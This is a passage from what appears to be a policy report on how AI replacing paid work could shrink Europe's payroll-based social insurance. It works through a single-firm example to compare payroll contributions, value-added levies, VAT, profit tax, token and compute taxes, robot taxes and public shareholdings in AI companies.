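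Layoff counts miss people whom firms never hired and freelancers who lose clients, and they can include cuts that companies would have made without AI. But a loss large enough to damage social insurance would show up in total employment or pay, and so far none has.

One reason may be timing. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, president of the Eurogroup of finance ministers, described AI as an investment shock, a productivity shock and a distributional shock that could arrive at different times, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces AI reckoning, Eurogroup president warns* (2026). Building data centres creates jobs before the finished systems can replace any, so high employment during the construction boom is weak evidence about employment afterwards.

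### How a real break would differ from the 1980s

A moderately large AI shock could at first look much like the early 1980s, when West Germany's labour share fell by about five points in six years. That was slightly more than the fall in the benchmark scenario for the EU, and the wage base survived. The size and speed of a fall alone therefore don't show whether it will last.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a labour share that dips while AI spreads and then recovers to a level that depends on how many new tasks appear for people. It ends up at about 40 per cent with few new tasks and 67 per cent with many. Evidence about what happens to displaced workers is therefore more useful for estimating lost labour tax revenue than the number of jobs AI can do.

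| What to watch | A temporary shift | A lasting loss of the wage base |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Falls after a recession, then steadies | Keeps falling through a boom |
| People who lose work to AI | Find jobs at similar pay | Stay out of work or accept much lower pay |
| Pay subject to contributions | Shrinks because of exemptions, small jobs or self-employment | Shrinks even where the rules and types of contract are unchanged |
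| Payments to foreign AI suppliers | Small compared with firms' wage bills | Grow as those wage bills shrink |

The evidence for a real break would be strong if all four signs appeared in several countries at once, and most clearly in the industries that use AI most. One sign alone would not be enough. A weak job market, for example, could push displaced workers into worse jobs for a few years, and firms might buy more AI services while also hiring.

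Annual tax statistics would show a break in the wage trend late, since the Commission's 2026 figures describe 2024. Social insurance funds could notice it much earlier, because employers report wages to them every month.

Long advises governments not to change the tax base on the assumption that labour income will decline. Ieong and colleagues warn that governments that wait for proof of mass displacement may have only drastic options left, such as austerity or default. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments build the capacity to collect other taxes before they need it, and much of that capacity would be useful even if wages did not fall.

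## What each tax base would collect if AI replaced paid work

Which taxes a government should prepare depends on how AI enters companies' accounts. Supporters of the machine tax pictured a firm that buys a robot and writes it off over several years. A firm that replaces staff with AI may buy no new equipment and instead pay a subscription, which it deducts as an ordinary expense.

The table shows the accounts of a firm that sells only to consumers in its own country. The firm replaces staff who make up two thirds of its wage bill with a foreign AI service that costs half as much. In the last column, its competitors have done the same, and it has to pass the whole saving on to customers. Amounts are in millions of euros, and the accounts leave out the taxes themselves.

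| | Before | With the AI subscription | After the price falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Materials | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Foreign AI subscription | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Depreciation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Profit | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| **Payroll contribution at 20%** | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| **Levy on gross value added at 15%** | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| **Levy on net value added at 16%** | 12 | 8.8 | 5.6 |
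| **VAT at 12% of final sales** | 12 | 12 | 9.6 |
| **Profit tax at 25%** | 3.75 | 8.75 | 3.75 |

The payroll contribution loses two thirds of its revenue. The levy on gross value added loses only a quarter at first, because half of the lost wages become profit, which the levy also taxes. The other half goes abroad as a deductible fee. Once competition has eliminated the extra profit, the levy raises half of its original revenue.

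VAT holds up best because it depends only on what customers spend, but if the firm exported everything, VAT would raise nothing from it in any column. The figures cover only one firm. Customers who save 20 will spend some of it elsewhere, which raises some VAT, but the people who lost 40 in wages will spend less.

Profit tax replaces 5 of the 8 lost in payroll contributions, but this revenue goes to the treasury and lasts only while the firm keeps its saving as profit.

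A graded payroll contribution can fail less obviously, when a whole industry adopts AI. In the simplest French proposal, a firm's rate depended on how its ratio of value added to wages compared with its industry's. If only the example firm takes out the AI subscription, its ratio rises from 1.33 to 3 and its rate from 20 to 45 per cent, so it pays 9, the same as under the gross levy. If every competitor does the same, the industry's ratio also rises to 3, everyone's rate returns to 20 per cent, and each firm pays 4. A government could prevent this by comparing firms with a past year, but the contribution would then amount to a levy on value added.

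### Renting and buying from abroad

If the AI supplier were in the same country, it would owe the levy on its own value added, so the fund would recover most of the 3 that the firm saves. Renting reduces the fund's revenue mainly when the owner of the equipment is abroad or exempt.

A gross levy also gives firms a reason to rent from abroad. If the firm ran the AI on its own equipment, with extra depreciation of 20 a year, its gross value added would stay at 80 and it would owe 12, compared with 9 if it rents. It would owe 8.8 either way under the net levy.

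An add-back rule closes this gap by requiring the firm to include certain costs in its tax base. With the subscription added back, the gross levy raises 12 again, or 9 after the price falls. Schratzenstaller and colleagues list rents, leases, licence fees and charges for capital-intensive services as candidates. They think whether to add these back matters most when the recipient is abroad, and suggest drawing on Germany's local business tax, which already has such rules.

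The German rules would raise little revenue here. They add back a quarter of certain financing costs above an allowance, and count only a quarter of a licence fee as a financing cost, so at most a sixteenth of the fee enters the tax base. For a fee of 20, that is at most 1.25, which would yield about 0.2 at the 15 per cent rate. The rules do not cover ordinary services, so an AI company could avoid even this by selling a service instead of a licence.

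A full add-back would tax the same income twice if the supplier were domestic. In 2002, the economists Bach and Vesper proposed avoiding this for rents and interest by having the firm that pays them add them to its tax base and the firm that receives them subtract them. Applying this rule to AI fees would raise the same total wherever the supplier was based. A rule that singled out foreign suppliers would be simpler, but would probably conflict with the EU's free movement of services.

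The government would still have to decide which services to add back to the levy's base. A foreign call centre that charged 20 for the same work would shrink that base by as much as the AI service would. If the government added back all services, the levy would approach a turnover tax, which taxes the same work repeatedly.

### Profit shifting and the global minimum tax

Suppose the firm belongs to a multinational group and pays a sister company abroad a further 10 to use software or a brand. If the price stays at 100, the firm's profit tax falls by 2.5 and its levy on value added by 1.5. Payroll contributions and VAT don't change.

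The main international measure against profit shifting is the global minimum tax of 15 per cent on groups with annual revenue above 750 million euros. If a subsidiary pays less, the country where it is based can collect the difference. If that country doesn't, the parent company's country usually can. The customer's country generally gets nothing. If the AI supplier books a profit of 15 on the subscription in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, the minimum tax raises another 1.5, but none of it goes to social insurance in the country where the workers lost their jobs. Under a January 2026 agreement, groups with American parents are exempt from most of these rules, but not from a minimum tax that a country charges on profits booked there.

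The minimum tax makes shifting profit less attractive. Moving 10 of profit from a country with a 25 per cent tax to one with no tax used to save 2.5. With 15 per cent due abroad, it saves 1. A 15 per cent levy on value added would undo much of this, because the payment that shifts the profit would also cut the firm's levy by up to 1.5. A government that introduces such a levy needs to add payments within a group back into the levy's base, even if it already applies the minimum tax.

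### Debt, contractors and split companies

Debt is a problem only for profit taxes. If the firm pays 10 in interest to a sister company, its profit tax falls by 2.5, while both levies on value added stay the same, as would IRAP. EU countries generally let companies deduct net interest only up to 30 per cent of their earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. In the middle column, that limit would be 12, so the firm could still deduct the whole 10.

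The accounting professor Bret Bogenschneider has suggested to a US senator's staff that they phase out the deduction for interest on money borrowed to invest in AI or robots, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. A company with several projects could easily get around this by borrowing for new offices and paying for the AI with its own cash.

Replacing employees with contractors shrinks both payroll and value added. If the remaining staff, who earn 20, become self-employed and invoice for their work, the payroll contribution falls from 4 to nothing and the gross levy falls from 9 to 6. The contractors would owe the missing 3 themselves, unless they fell under an exemption for small businesses. Governments can charge contributions on self-employed income or treat people who work for a single client as employees. Either rule would also help the present payroll system.

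Exemptions and graded rates also encourage owners to split companies, as Danish politicians feared in 1987. If the contribution rate rose with depreciation, an owner could put the staff in one company and the equipment in another. The company with the staff would pay the lowest rate, and the one with the equipment would have no wages to pay contributions on. The usual answer is to treat companies under common control as one, but this would not stop a firm from closing a department and buying the work from an independent supplier.

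### VAT on imported AI services

VAT already covers services from abroad. A business in the EU that imports a service declares the VAT on it and normally deducts the same amount in the same return. The example firm would declare and deduct 2.4 on its subscription, and still charge its customers the full 12. When a consumer subscribes to a foreign chatbot, the provider must charge VAT at the rate of the consumer's country.

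Banks, insurers and hospitals can't deduct the VAT on what they buy, because most of what they sell is exempt from VAT. A bank that replaced staff with the same subscription would have to pay the 2.4 in VAT, although it had paid none on their wages. In these industries, VAT already works a little like a tax on replacing employees with AI. A value-added contribution would need special rules to have the same effect on banks.

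### Robots and replaced salaries

Charging AI directly seems a simpler way to recover the 8 lost in payroll contributions. The Geneva law professor Xavier Oberson proposed a tax on the salary that a robot's work would have earned. He took the idea from Switzerland, where homeowners pay tax on the rent their homes could bring in. A 20 per cent contribution on the 40 of replaced wages would raise 8.

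The tax office can count the 40 replaced workers only because the firm used to employ them. A new competitor that used AI from its first day would owe nothing, because it would have replaced nobody. Growing firms would also be hard to assess, because an official would have to estimate how many people they would have hired without AI.

The machines are also hard to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The economist Spencer Bastani told Transformer that it is difficult in practice to separate machines that replace workers from those that make workers more productive. The same AI subscription can do either, depending on the firm. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, said in 2024 that Europe should tax AI but admitted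 he was unsure how.

AI companies are also hard to define. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a firm that adapts someone else's model should count as a developer, and expect companies to relabel or split their activities to stay outside any definition. They also discuss taxing what companies advertise as AI. That would be easier to check, but a software company could avoid the tax by dropping the word from its marketing.

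### Tokens and AI revenue

Most recent proposals come from the United States, and many would tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. In August 2026 three House Democrats introduced a bill, H.R. 10044, to charge large AI companies 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 per cent, and the money would pay for jobs in construction, infrastructure and care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has proposed a tax of 10 per cent on token charges. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, suggested "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data but did not specify the fraction.

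Tokens would be a poor base for a fixed charge. Providers write the software that divides text into tokens, so they can lower the count without changing the service. The price of a token has also fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year, according to a critic cited in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. At that pace, a charge set at 10 per cent of the price would be 20 times the price a year later.

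Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define their token tax as a percentage of the bill, which avoids both problems. They want the cloud companies that run the models to check the providers' figures. If that failed, officials would assume an average number of tokens for each type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that only this last method would work now.

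They also exempt AI services sold to businesses, as do Korinek and Lockwood, who want to avoid taxing the same product repeatedly along a supply chain. This is sound tax design, but the token tax would then raise nothing from the example firm and would in effect be a higher rate of VAT on consumer chatbots.

The following table shows what a European country would collect if it applied each idea to the firm's subscription of 20:

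| Tax | What it charges | Revenue in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax with business use exempt | AI services sold to consumers | 0 |
| Tax on robots, chips or data centres | Equipment inside the country | 0 |
| Revenue levy at H.R. 10044's lowest rate | 3% of AI revenue | 0.6 |
| Weinberg's surcharge | 10% of token charges | 2 |
| Add-back under a gross value-added levy | 15% of the subscription | 3 |
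| Contribution on replaced salaries | 20% of the wages saved | 8 |

A tax on AI subscriptions alone would have to be 40 per cent to replace the lost contributions. At that rate, many firms would download a free model and run it themselves, leaving no bill to tax. Faivre and Cen suggest combining a tax on purchased AI with one on data centres to discourage this.

### Computing power

Electricity is far easier to measure than tokens. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' power use. US Representative Andrea Salinas wants a federal tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with a capacity above one megawatt. She expects it to raise 1.76 billion dollars a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Bloomberg Government puts US payroll taxes at 1.8 trillion dollars in 2026, so her tax would raise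 less than 0.1 per cent of that amount.

The revenue from a tax on computing power also depends little on how much work AI replaces. Irwin and colleagues point out that if a developer halves the calculations a model needs to write the same text, the tax falls by half, although the text replaces just as much human work. Data centres can also move, and a European country would collect nothing when its companies use servers in Oregon.

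Economists disagree on whether governments should tax AI equipment. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing robots and computing power for now because it would discourage investment, and compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, and that this could happen soon.

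### Which bases hold up best

The example becomes more realistic, and the insurance funds do worse, when several of these changes happen together. Suppose the firm has replaced its staff, competition has cut its price to 80, and it pays the extra licence fee of 10 to its sister company.

| Base | Revenue before | Revenue after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 12 | 9.6 | 80% |
| Gross value added, with AI and licence fees added back | 12 | 9 | 75% |
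| Gross value added | 12 | 4.5 | 38% |
| Net value added | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Profit | 3.75 | 1.25 | 33% |
| Wages | 12 | 4 | 33% |

Without add-back rules, value added is hardly a better base than wages. The gross levy brings in only 0.5 more than the payroll contribution, and the net levy brings in no more than the contribution does. Such a small gain would do little to justify a new annual tax declaration. With full add-back rules, the gross levy brings in almost as much as VAT.

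The ranking depends on the AI service being foreign and competition being strong. A country with its own AI companies would keep more of the value added, and a firm with few competitors would have more taxable profit. VAT ranks first if revenue is the only criterion, but shoppers pay it, including people who have lost their jobs, rather than the company that sells the AI.

### If AI profits are monopoly profits

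A government that wants the AI company itself to pay needs to know how much of the subscription is monopoly profit. Suppose serving the example firm costs the supplier 5, and the other 15 is profit it can earn because it has no serious rival. Suppose too that it loses customers steadily as its price rises, with none left at 35. The supplier's most profitable price is then

price = (35 + cost of service) ÷ 2 = (35 + 5) ÷ 2 = 20

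A tax on the supplier's profit doesn't change this price, so the supplier's owners bear the tax. A fixed charge of 2 per subscription raises the cost to 7 and the price to 21, so customers pay half of the charge. A 10 per cent levy on revenue takes about the same amount but raises the price only to about 20.3. The supplier loses a tenth of its revenue whatever price it sets, so it has little reason to change the price. If the service cost nothing to provide, the levy would not change the price.

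A revenue levy is close to a tax on monopoly profit when serving customers is cheap. This matters for countries that import AI, because a foreign company can move its profits elsewhere more easily than it can hide its sales.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* tests this for a country like Britain that pays foreign AI owners. It assumes, rather than estimates, that those owners' monopoly profit equals about 13 per cent of the country's output.

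| Tax | Revenue, % of output | Share of the country's capital that ends up in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation tax only | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees leaving the country | 4.0, paid out to residents | 40% |

Corporation tax raises almost nothing because firms deduct the licence fee and competition removes their other profits. Robots are easy to tax because they stay where they work, but they earn little monopoly profit. The ownership figures are less reliable than the ranking because, in the model, foreign owners can spend their earnings only on the country's own assets.

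In this model, companies can reduce what they owe under the revenue levy by changing where they book their sales, but not by moving servers abroad. When owners can shift sales more easily, revenue from a combination of these taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output. Tax treaties also limit how much countries may tax licence fees. The United States might retaliate too, and Irwin and colleagues recall that it threatened tariffs over Europe's digital services taxes. They recommend that countries act as a group.

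If competition drove the AI subscription down to its cost of 5, AI companies would have no monopoly profit left and would have to pass any levy on to their customers through higher prices. But the example firm would then send only 5 abroad. If it still charged 100, its gross value added would be 75, and the ordinary levy would raise 11.25. A country that imports AI could therefore protect much of its tax base by encouraging competition between suppliers, and free models from Chinese laboratories already put pressure on prices. However, the levy would raise only 6 if the firm passed the whole saving on to its own customers.

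Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so far not profitable and pay no US federal corporate income tax. The large profits are at companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which supply chips and data centres, and those profits may be temporary.

### Public shares in AI companies

Shares let a government benefit from future profits without taxing them each year. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in the *Time* article *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. A company can pay a tax in shares before it makes a profit, and the state's income then grows with the company's.

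European governments can't easily demand shares in an American parent company, so most would have to buy them. Share prices already reflect the profits investors expect. If shares cost 25 times a company's annual profit, a public fund would have to invest 200 million euros to earn the 8 million a year that the example firm no longer pays in contributions. The government would first need to save or borrow the 200 million.

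Korinek and Lockwood describe public shareholdings as a form of insurance, which is the right description for a country that has to buy its shares. If AI companies earn far more than investors expect, the shares gain value just as payroll contributions are shrinking. If competition eliminates those profits, the shares lose value, but companies and households get cheaper AI.
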